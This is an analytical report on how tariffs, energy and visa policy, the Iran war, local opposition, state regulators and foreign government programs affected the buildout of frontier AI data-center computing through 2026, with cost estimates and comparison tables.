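Data centers avoid much of the cost of the metals duties. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, which the tech trade group CCIA paid for, finds that the duties don't apply to server racks, networking parts or the boards that hold AI chips, which together make up about 64% of a data center's cost. Backup generators and switchgear are also exempt, so the duties mainly affect structural steel and cooling units.

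The tariff rate on transformers is less certain. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026), certain grid equipment will get the 15% rate, but SMT007 Magazine lists both main types of transformer at 25%. The difference hardly matters to a frontier developer. If a 1-gigawatt site bought twenty transformers at a hypothetical $10 million each, a 25% duty would cost $50 million, about the value of 27 hours of the site's computing.

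A duty would do more damage if it delayed transformers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026), American manufacturers import half to three-quarters of the steel cores they use in distribution transformers, the smaller kind near the end of the grid. Those cores have faced a 50% duty since August 2025, and nearly all domestic cores use steel from a single company. So the tariffs make it more expensive to build transformers in the United States as well as to import them. But transformer prices had already risen by about 40% after inflation between 2020 and 2024. One consultancy estimated that the wait for distribution transformers fell from two years in 2024 to 30 weeks by mid-2025. The tariffs may have slowed further improvement, but they didn't cause the shortage.

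### The exemption for AI chips

The chip tariff has been much less threatening in practice than it looks. In January 2026, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips but exempted those for use in US data centers. CCIA notes in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that the exemption covers only facilities above 100 megawatts, which is no obstacle for frontier training sites.

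*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers paid almost none of the 25% duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the US in the first half of 2026. At the full rate, they would have paid up to $36 billion.

The exemption is provisional. The commerce secretary was due to update Trump on the data-center chip market by July 1, but *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) found in late August that no report had appeared. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The broad tariff's rates were still unpublished in late November, though Taiwan had negotiated a zero rate within a quota and at most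 15% beyond it (UDN, *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, roughly "Chip industry clears the first hurdle and prepares for Section 232").

CCIA calculates that without the exemption, a 25% tariff on chips and servers would add 15.6% to the cost of building a data center, or about $4.7 billion for a $30 billion site. CCIA lobbies against the tariff, but its figure is reasonable, since CSIS estimates that chips alone account for 54% of the cost.

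CSIS's most alarming estimate, that a 100% tariff on all chips would add $1.4 trillion to a $2.7 trillion buildout, is less reliable. That figure equals the value of all the chips in the buildout, but CSIS also assumes that the US imports only 60% of the chips it uses. Taxing just those imports at 100% would add about $860 billion.

None of this raised costs in 2026. The threat of a tariff may even have led some companies to buy servers sooner, so they could import them before it took effect.

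### How much the tariffs added

No published estimate measures exactly what tariffs cost frontier data centers in 2026, but two estimates cover parts of it. CRE Daily's *Data Center Costs Surge Amid Tariffs Driving Projects Overseas* cites a McKinsey estimate that tariffs could add over $1 million per megawatt, or about 10%, to the cost of constructing a data center's building and its power and cooling equipment. Instrumental's *AI Data Centers Paid $6B+ In Tariffs In 2025* estimates only $120,000 of duty on a $3 million to $4 million rack of AI chips, because about 80% of its parts enter duty-free. Instrumental sells to manufacturers, and its figure is a rough calculation.

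For a 1-gigawatt site with $20 billion of equipment, these add up to:

$1 billion on construction + $0.6 to $0.8 billion on equipment = $1.6 to $1.8 billion

The estimated tariff cost is 5% to 6% of a $30 billion site. That is probably too high for 2026, because both estimates date from 2025 and include broad tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. If half of the cost remained, tariffs would have added about 3%.

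Other price increases mattered more. ConstructConnect reports that in the year to August 2026, prices rose by 22.5% for steel mill products and 27.1% for semiconductors. A 27% increase on 54% of the budget would make a data center about 15% more expensive. The semiconductor index covers many kinds of chips, so this estimate may not match what AI companies paid. Tariffs can't explain much of the increase for chips that entered duty-free.

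The administration has been rebuilding the tariffs the court struck down. It now relies on Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices, and already has one set of tariffs in place over forced labor, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* On November 25, the president's trade office (USTR, 2026) proposed another set over excess factory capacity in 14 economies. The proposed rates run from 15% to 35%, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026), and none has taken effect.

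Servers, storage and chips are again mostly exempt from the new tariffs, but lithium-ion batteries aren't, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. The final decision is due by March 11, 2027, so the tariffs could make solar-and-battery systems more expensive from that spring.

### Wind and solar power

A solar-and-battery system takes about two years to build, which makes it one of the quickest ways to power a large site without the grid. Yet the administration made solar and wind projects harder to build while it was asking for more electricity.

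The July 2025 tax law ended federal tax credits for wind and solar projects early. A project that started construction after July 4, 2026 has to be running by the end of 2027 to qualify, while batteries kept their credit for longer. The change could have sped up projects in 2026, because developers had good reason to start construction before the July deadline.

Losing the credit also wouldn't stop a rich company from using solar power. Off-grid solar and batteries would cost the 1-gigawatt site in the earlier example about $2.4 billion a year. If that price included a 30% credit on the whole system, losing the credit would add about $1 billion a year, or 6% of the value of the site's computing. Ordinary electricity customers are far more sensitive to price, so the larger effect may be that utilities add less solar power to the grid.

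The Interior Department has caused delays that money can't easily fix. In July 2025 it began requiring the secretary's office to approve routine decisions on wind and solar projects. In October it canceled a joint environmental review of seven Nevada solar projects with a planned capacity of about 6.2 gigawatts, although their developers could still apply separately. Those projects were still being planned, so they were very unlikely to have supplied a data center in 2026 anyway.

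In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended work on five offshore wind farms under construction, with about 5.8 gigawatts of capacity. Courts had let all five resume by early February. The largest, a 2.6-gigawatt project off Virginia, will supply Dominion, the utility for Northern Virginia's data centers. The pause of a few weeks cost the project's owner money, but it did not lengthen the wait for a data center that still needed a substation.

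These policies will probably do more harm from 2027. A solar project abandoned in the summer of 2025 would have opened around the summer of 2027, when PJM's shortfalls begin.

### Foreign workers and research

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for twelve months, on new H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. Immigration officials later explained that the fee didn't apply to foreign students already in the country who switched to an H-1B, so frontier companies could still hire from a large pool of graduates without paying it.

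They could also afford the fee. A company that hired 1,000 researchers from abroad would pay $100 million, the value of a little over two days of computing at the 1-gigawatt site. Universities and small startups would find $100,000 per person much harder to pay.

Restrictions on students take longer to affect AI companies. The government stopped scheduling new student-visa interviews for about three weeks in the spring of 2025, and a survey by the Institute of International Education found that new international enrollment fell by 17% that autumn. A student starting a five-year doctorate that autumn would finish in 2030. American AI companies have long relied on researchers who first came as students, so the loss could be serious by then. But it can't have removed many experienced people from frontier laboratories by 2026.

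The National Science Foundation canceled more than a thousand research grants in 2025, many on education or diversity rather than AI. The administration also proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of that cut. Frontier companies pay for their own training runs, so fewer grants wouldn't slow the next model. Some academics who lost funding may even have joined those companies, which would speed up the companies' work a little in the short run. Over a decade, though, the companies would have fewer trained people to hire and fewer published ideas to use.

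### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran at the end of February 2026. Though not an AI policy, the war was a federal decision that could have made AI more expensive, because it mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 10, 2026) examined what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months, and concluded that the war probably wouldn't matter much for the AI industry as a whole. Josh You, who wrote it, cautioned that he was no expert on war or energy.

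The closure cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by around 70%. American prices stayed stable because US export terminals were already at capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't get more American gas by paying more. US data centers were therefore largely protected from the price increase.

Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which depends on imported gas. But the chipmaker TSMC spent less than 3% of its 2024 revenue on electricity, so it could easily absorb a doubling of the price. Chip factories also need helium, and about a third of the world's supply comes from the Gulf. Chipmakers were expected to outbid other users for what was left.

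He was more worried about Gulf investment. The region invested tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. That is small beside the roughly $730 billion the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on outside investors than they do. Iran also attacked Amazon data centers in the region and threatened Stargate UAE, a site being built for OpenAI with a planned capacity of more than 1 gigawatt.

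The strait was still closed nearly three months into the war, according to The Next Web, and at least one data-center company had paused its investment decisions in the region. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long conflict could shrink the United Arab Emirates' economy by about 5% and Saudi Arabia's by about 3%. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Gulf governments nevertheless pressed on with their data centers. The Middle East Institute found that the war had strained these governments' budgets without removing their reasons to invest.

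Events in the United States fit You's forecast. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised their spending plans after the war began. There is no sign that the war held them back, though they might have raised their plans further without it.

### Bringing supply chains home

The administration argues that tariffs will make the buildout safer by moving production to the United States. The White House says more than 4 million tons of new steelmaking capacity should open within two years, and that two companies plan the first new American aluminum smelter in decades. It also reports that steel mills now use 77.2% of their capacity, up from 72.3% in 2017, and aluminum plants use 50.4%, up from 39%.

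Those figures support the tariffs only modestly. Other things changed between 2017 and 2026, and the share of capacity in use can rise because old plants close. The security argument is stronger, especially for chips. The United States fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs, so a blockade of Taiwan could do far more damage to American AI than any tariff.

But the tariffs raise costs before new US factories can open. CSIS reports that a US chip factory takes over three years on average to go from permitting to first production, so one started in response to the January 2026 tariff would open around 2029. The administration seems to recognize this delay, since it exempted data-center chips and gave grid equipment a lower rate until the end of 2027. It also cut the duty on some other equipment from 25% to 15% in June, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Updates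 Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026).

### Compared with the federal help

| Rank | Policy | Likely effect on frontier compute through 2026 | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tariffs | Small slowdown | Large if the chip exemption ends |
| 2 | War with Iran | Very small, mostly in the Gulf | Depends on Gulf revenue |
| 3 | Wind and solar limits | Very small | Less new power from 2027 |
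| 4 | Visa and research policy | Close to zero | Fewer researchers in the 2030s |

The order of the second and third is uncertain, because nobody has measured either effect on frontier compute.

Tariffs are the easiest of these policies to compare with the federal help, because tariffs and the July 2025 tax law both change the cost of a data center. The tax law lowered the after-tax price of servers bought in 2026 by 2.6%, which is about 1.7% of the cost of a whole data center. Tariffs that raised that total cost by 3% would more than cancel the savings. If companies respond to costs as older investment research suggests, a 3% increase would reduce what they build in 2026 by 1.5% to 3%, or $11 billion to $22 billion. On the same assumption, the tax law increased it by $6 billion to $12 billion.

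Both effects would be smaller if companies couldn't get more chips or power at any price. Suppliers also bore part of the tariffs, and may have accepted lower profits to keep their customers. Still, permitting reform, federal land and the nuclear orders had added almost nothing by the end of 2026, so there was little other help to offset the tariffs.

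## How far did local opposition and state regulators slow the buildout?

Local opposition and state regulators probably reduced frontier AI's computing capacity very little by the end of 2026. Residents, county boards and state agencies probably blocked or delayed more than a hundred data-center projects in 2025 and 2026, but none appears to have been a frontier training site close to opening. The effect will probably grow from 2027, because a project that still needs zoning approval is usually at least a year or two from opening.

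### Decisions Washington doesn't make

A county board can stop a data center by refusing to rezone the land, even if every federal agency supports the project. Local governments also rule on noise and traffic. States issue most air permits and decide how much water a site may take, and some, such as California, require their own environmental reviews, according to Mondaq. State utility commissions set retail electricity rates and usually review utilities' plans for new power plants.

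Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* concludes that even a supportive White House has limited control over local delays. The December 2026 permitting law does little to change that, because its limits on lawsuits apply to federal approvals, not county zoning votes.

### What the counts include

Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks opposition to data centers, produces the most widely quoted figures. Its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* reports that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in about three months. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* covers all of 2025, and its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports a new quarterly record. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the figures for the following quarter.

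| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 6 blocked, others delayed | $64 billion |
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Dozens | $152 billion to $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

These totals vary widely from quarter to quarter because a few huge projects dominate them. A single quarter accounts for almost two-thirds of the 2025 total. Adding the quarters together could also count a project twice if opponents delayed it in one quarter and blocked it in the next.

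Data Center Watch calls a project blocked if local authorities deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. A delayed project has fallen behind schedule, but its developer is still seeking approval. If a developer withdraws a project and proposes a similar one nearby, the group treats the second as a separate project, so the first still counts as blocked.

Data Center Watch warns against blaming opposition alone for delays, since power supply, regulation and market conditions also hold projects up. The consulting firm Exponent (2025) makes the same point and notes that the group compiled its first report partly with language models. Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports, which gives it some reason to stress the risk from opposition.

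The dollar figures are hard to convert into computing capacity. One blocked project in Virginia would have cost $500 million for 50 megawatts, or $10 billion per gigawatt. That is a third of the typical cost given by Epoch AI, presumably because the project's figure leaves out the chips. The $130 billion for early 2026 could therefore represent about 4 to 13 gigawatts.

Some of that capacity would never have been built anyway. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity announced for 2026 showed no sign of construction in February. If a county rejects a project that has no customer, financing or power, the total for blocked investment rises but the amount of computing stays the same.

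### Cancelled, delayed or moved

Data Center Watch's first report counts $18 billion of projects as blocked, but $14 billion of that was a single project near Phoenix by the developer Tract. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 after residents objected to its height, noise and demands on local resources. In August, Tract announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. So more than three-quarters of the "blocked" investment had a new site within three months. The company behind the $500 million Virginia project also returned, proposing a building a third of the size on the same land.

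The other $46 billion was for delayed projects, including $42.7 billion for three in Virginia. The largest was the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, which faced at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, but the plaintiffs appealed, and the project was still on hold in March 2025.

Cancellations became more common. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that the firm Relae counted 16 projects, worth $64 billion, that stopped because of community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments denied seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. This count is better evidence of growing opposition than the combined totals, though a cancelled project can still reappear elsewhere.

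### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused grid approvals for data centers, which surprised many people because Texas had seemed one of the easiest places to build. He ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a connection through ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, and required regulators to finish it before any such project moved forward (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). ERCOT also delayed Batch Zero, its first joint review of large connection requests (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026).

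ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, and about 90% of that was for data centers. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, those data centers would cost about $12.8 trillion. If the four hyperscalers spent the equivalent of their entire 2026 capex in Texas every year, paying for them would take more than 17 years. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, had already said much of the load would never come.

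The pause had large gaps. TechSpot reports that it didn't cover El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's territory, or projects that bring their own power and don't connect to the grid. Texas Standard adds that many other data centers didn't need ERCOT's approval.

Abbott closed part of the gap on September 21 by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). The halt could affect a site with its own gas turbines, which need air permits. But the agency's automated system kept clearing some construction permits until two advocacy groups noticed, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency then suspended those permits and shut the system down.

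The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, eight weeks after the order. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, that would buy about 0.8 gigawatts, so this is the frontier-scale project the freeze most likely delayed. But SpaceX was still planning the site, so the freeze couldn't have reduced computing capacity in 2026.

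The separate pause on grid approvals depended on the full audit, which ERCOT planned to report on December 10, so it delayed new connections by at least four months. Projects that already had approval continued during the pause. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site. Epoch AI calculates that this amounts to 618 megawatts, about twice the April figure.

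### Moratoria, taxes and the November vote

Other governments paused data centers more directly. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, according to an announcement linked in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in the spring, but the governor vetoed it. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, at the center of the country's largest data-center market, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

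Many local governments adopted moratoria before anyone had proposed a data center in their area. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts through 2031, citing its water supply, and Harpersville, Alabama, adopted one for six months because developers had approached neighboring communities. These moratoria limit where companies can build later, but they don't cancel any planned computing capacity.

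Developers can challenge such restrictions in court, and Techstrong IT reports that some attempts by Texas localities to limit data centers met legal challenges. Even a developer that wins may lose months, so looking for a county with fewer restrictions will often be faster.

States have also begun to reconsider tax breaks. Data Center Watch connects the rollback of tax abatements to the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota in 2025. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or attach conditions to incentives, and that Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on data centers' electricity use. If a state with a 6% sales tax ended its sales-tax exemption for data center equipment, a 1-gigawatt site with $20 billion of equipment would cost $1.2 billion more. That is 4% of the total cost, more than twice what the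 federal tax law saved on purchases made in 2026.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the limits apply only to data centers above 25 megawatts. That is enough to run about 19,000 H100s but is less than 3% of Colossus 2's power, so a cap at that level rules out a frontier training site. But state law often protects already approved projects, and the votes came too late to affect what opened in 2026.

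The Texas result may matter more. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised to keep data-center approvals paused until the legislature passes stricter laws. It's unclear how much the issue contributed to her victory. In September, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that candidates' positions on data centers consistently decided elections.

### How a large-load rate works

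State commissions use special rates for large loads so that other customers don't have to pay for grid equipment that a data center asked for and never used. In Ohio, large data centers served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the capacity in their contract for up to 12 years, as Faivre and Cen explain:

billed capacity = the larger of (capacity used, 85% of contracted capacity)

A data center that contracts for 1,000 megawatts and uses 600 therefore pays for 850. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 per megawatt-year, its minimum bill would be $85 million a year, or about $1 billion over 12 years.

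The minimum payment alone wouldn't protect other customers if a developer signed a contract and then canceled or went bankrupt. Utilities therefore often ask for a deposit or proof of financial strength upfront, and charge an exit fee to customers that leave early. At the same hypothetical price, a deposit of one year's minimum payments would be $85 million, and an exit fee of three years' payments would be $255 million.

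These sums are small for a real frontier site, since $85 million is about 0.5% of the $16 billion of computing that the 1-gigawatt site in the earlier example produces each year. But some developers ask five utilities to serve the same project and plan to build it only once. If all five utilities had this rate, such a developer would have to promise more than $5 billion in minimum payments, so it has good reason to withdraw four of the requests.

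AEP Ohio reported that requests from data centers fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13 after regulators approved the rate in 2025. Some of the 17 gigawatts that dropped out may have been real projects, since some small developers may have lacked the money for guarantees and others may have moved to states with easier terms. But the approval also allowed the utility to end its pause on new connections, and the shorter queue left it fewer speculative projects to plan for. The rate may well have helped the richest companies connect sooner.

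Other states are taking similar steps. Mondaq reports that more than 20 are considering laws on large electricity loads. A 2025 Texas law already requires developers to prove they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and disclose duplicate requests for electric service within the state.

### Did anyone stop a frontier training site?

Opposition delayed some hyperscaler projects, including Amazon's $6 billion plan for King George County, Virginia, and a $12 billion project in Culpeper County that may have been meant for Google or Meta. There is no sign that either project was for frontier training.

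None of the five large sites that Epoch AI expected to reach 1 gigawatt in 2026 appears among the blocked projects. xAI kept operating Colossus 2 despite strong objections. Tom's Hardware reports that 59 gas turbines without permits had powered the site and polluted mostly Black communities in Mississippi. Meta signed a 7-gigawatt agreement for its Hyperion site in Louisiana.

Timing also limits the possible effect. If a large data center takes 18 months to build, one that failed to get approval in the second quarter of 2025 would have opened in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest. Almost everything that opponents stopped in 2026 would have opened in 2027 or later.

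Companies with many possible sites could also move, as Tract did. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) counts more than 500 counties and municipalities that restricted or banned data centers in 2026. That is only about 2% of the roughly 22,500 in the country, though these measures are probably more common where power and fiber-optic connections are good. Moving is still expensive, because a new location may need a new grid study and a three-month delay would cost the 1-gigawatt site about $4 billion of computing.

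ABI Research expects the 70 gigawatts already under construction to go ahead mostly as planned, and sees the main risk in another 276 gigawatts still in planning. The planned total surely includes many projects that would never be built. Goldman Sachs expects all US data centers to need only 66 gigawatts in 2027, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* (roughly "Resistance to data centers grows"). The same article reports that banks now look more closely at local support and permits before they lend. This scrutiny could hurt smaller developers even in places without a ban, while Amazon or Microsoft can pay for land and early work themselves.

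### Did federal promotion feed the backlash?

President Trump's support for data centers may have turned local disputes into a national one. In 2026 he said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor". A survey cited by Fortune (2026) found that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, so most opponents are not reacting to a data center near their home. This is only limited evidence that the dispute has become national, because few Americans of any opinion live near a data center.

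Local opposition to data centers began before Trump's policies. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials over a data center in June 2023, and voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who supported an Amazon project in November 2024. These disputes were about noise, water, land and electricity bills. Of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts, 55% were Republicans, so the opposition is hard to explain as a reaction against a Republican president.

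Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that growing opposition had brought Trump to the industry's defense by August 2026, so his promotion was partly a response to the backlash. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that 66% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their area, including majorities of both parties. Federal promotion may have made some opponents angrier, but the speed of the buildout and fear of higher bills probably explain more of their anger.

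## Did governments outside the United States add to the pace?

Governments outside the United States probably added almost nothing to frontier training compute by the end of 2026. The first part of Stargate UAE, the foreign site most clearly meant for a frontier developer, wasn't due to open until December. The EU's largest projects were still plans, and China had plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. Even a program that finished on time might mainly have moved chips between countries, because chipmakers couldn't meet demand.

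### Where the chips are

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and China had 14%. The European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute. All the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

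In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated New Carlisle's computing capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents and Colossus 2's at 1,475,000. Both had passed 1 gigawatt since September, counting only the power for computing equipment. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database were all in the United States.

### When the chips would have been used anyway

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. So if a government subsidizes a site with 100,000 chips, most of them probably come out of somebody else's order. The world's total hardly changes, but frontier developers can gain or lose:

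change in frontier compute = chips moved × (frontier share at the new site − frontier share where the chips would have gone)

Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Suppose 40% of the 100,000 chips would otherwise have gone to frontier developers. If the chips went to a site that mainly serves universities and small firms, and only 10% were used for frontier AI, frontier developers would have 30,000 fewer chips. If the site were reserved for OpenAI, frontier developers would have 60,000 more, taken from other users.

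A foreign site can raise the world's total computing capacity if it has power ready for chips that would otherwise sit in storage, as some of Microsoft's did in late 2025. But few countries build faster than the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large site takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Their estimate for the United Arab Emirates is 22 months, not counting any delay from the war with Iran. A company waiting for power in Northern Virginia could go abroad, but it could also save years by moving to Texas.

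Subsidies could also encourage chipmakers to expand, though a new chip factory takes years to build. Supply was already growing fast. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is four times the combined minimum planned for the EU's five largest sites.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host more of the buildout, so that authoritarian countries don't take the lead. They don't call for a faster buildout overall, and a subsidy that only moves chips from one country to another could serve their goal.

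### The programs compared

Announced totals often mix public and private money, so they are a poor guide to what governments paid. In the table, "n.c." means not confirmed and "H100e" means H100-equivalents.

| Program | Public money committed | Public money spent | Planned | Running at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Growth Zones | £202 million guarantee; total n.c. | n.c. | 6 GW of AI capacity nationally by 2030 | n.c. |
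| UK public supercomputers | n.c. | n.c. | n.c. | n.c. |
| EU AI Factories | n.c. | n.c. | 19 sites, up to 475,000 H100e | n.c. |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund | n.c. | 5 sites, at least 500,000 H100e | None begun by June; later status n.c. |
| France | n.c. (€109 billion of pledges in all) | n.c. | Largest site 1.1 million H100e | n.c. |
| UAE | n.c. | n.c. | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate | n.c.; 200 MW due in December |
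| Saudi Arabia | n.c. | n.c. | 1.9 GW by 2030 | n.c. |
| India | 20-year tax holiday; cost n.c. | n.c. | n.c. | n.c. |
| Japan | n.c. | n.c. | n.c. | n.c. |
| South Korea | n.c. | n.c. | n.c. | No major site publicly known in June |
| China | Up to $47.5 billion from 2024 | Over $150 billion since 2014 | Horinger: 141,000 H100e in 2028 | Horinger: 81,000 H100e, perhaps 104,000 |

(China's money covers its whole AI supply chain. Horinger is one Huawei site.)

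### Britain's zones

The UK's AI Growth Zones offer data centers cheaper electricity, faster planning decisions and faster grid connections. In September 2025 the government said a zone in the North East of England could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants*, by the blogger europeanpowell, reports that this was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that nobody had committed the money. It also reports that ten large data centers in the region had received planning permission six months before the zone existed. These findings come from a report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, which the blogger advised on. If they are right, the zone didn't cause those projects, though it could still help them get power.

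Public support is clearer in Lanarkshire, Scotland. The UK technology ministry's *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities* announced £8.2 billion of private investment there, with the American cloud company CoreWeave as a partner. In August 2026 the National Wealth Fund, a state investor, guaranteed £202 million of a £300 million financing package. According to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, the money will expand one data center and build a second. Epoch AI's estimate of Stargate UAE's cost, including chips, works out at about $38 million per megawatt of power for computing equipment. At that price, £300 million would pay for only 10 or 11 megawatts.

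Power was a bigger problem than planning. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a £2 billion AI data center at Loughton, near London. The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) says the local network operator had reportedly warned that enough power might not be available until the early to mid-2030s. Later that month the government promised to help "strategic" data centers move up the grid queue, but it had not yet decided which ones would qualify.

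Britain's data centers had a total capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts in April, and more than three-quarters of the sites were under 10 megawatts, according to Computer Weekly's *Data dive*. DSIT says the government increased its own AI computing power tenfold in a year. That computing power may still be small, and public supercomputers mostly serve researchers.

Microsoft may get the power it needs in Norway instead. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projected in August that a hydropowered site there, likely to be used by Microsoft, would have computing capacity equivalent to 265,000 H100 chips in the last quarter of 2026. Norway helps data centers by taxing their energy at a low rate, but a site like this mainly hosts an American company's work. It would add to the world's computing capacity only if Microsoft had no other building with power for the site's chips.

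### Gigafactories and French pledges

According to the think tank interface, the EU has one program for a network of AI Factories, which serve researchers and small companies, and another for five larger AI gigafactories, which would train and run frontier models. The European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in gigafactories in June 2025, the month the first Nvidia chips arrived at OpenAI's Abilene site. A year later, construction hadn't begun on any gigafactory, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

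Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The €20 billion fund is supposed to cover about a third of the cost, which implies about €60 billion for the five sites. Epoch AI's estimate for the first part of Stargate UAE implies a cost of about $30,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the minimum of 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost $15 billion, so the EU could afford sites several times as large if it found the chips and the power. It would also need developers able to train frontier models there.

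France has been more practical. It has identified twelve sites where land permitting is already done and four near power stations that could get power almost immediately. But much of the planned capacity will come later. The newsletter Silicon Continent ranks the largest planned French site 11th in the world, at 1.1 million H100s, fewer than Colossus 2 already had in November. MGX, the Emirati fund that invested in Stargate, is backing a French joint venture worth over $30 billion, and some of this money might otherwise have gone to American sites.

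### The Gulf

The Gulf programs are the most likely to add to frontier compute, because their main customers are American AI companies. OpenAI is to use Stargate UAE, though the Emirati company G42 will probably own the chips. State-backed companies in the UAE plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the electricity demand together. They are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centers, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

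Progress on the first 200 megawatts is hard to confirm. In February, the contractor reported that the building structures were up and electrical and mechanical work was well underway (Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In June, officials promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year (Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). At the end of October, The National reported that it was still unclear how far the work had got. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists current capacity as zero and projects 200 megawatts for December, but its latest satellite image dates from November 2025.

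If that part opened on schedule, it would have about 253,000 H100-equivalents, or 17% of Colossus 2's capacity. It would contribute almost nothing to models released in 2026, because OpenAI would have had only a few weeks to use it.

Growth after that depends on Washington as well as Abu Dhabi. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Epoch AI projects that the site will add almost 1.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027. If the site got only 100,000 chips that year, each would need the computing power of nearly 18 H100s, about seven times that of a Blackwell chip. The projection therefore seems to require a higher limit or other buyers.

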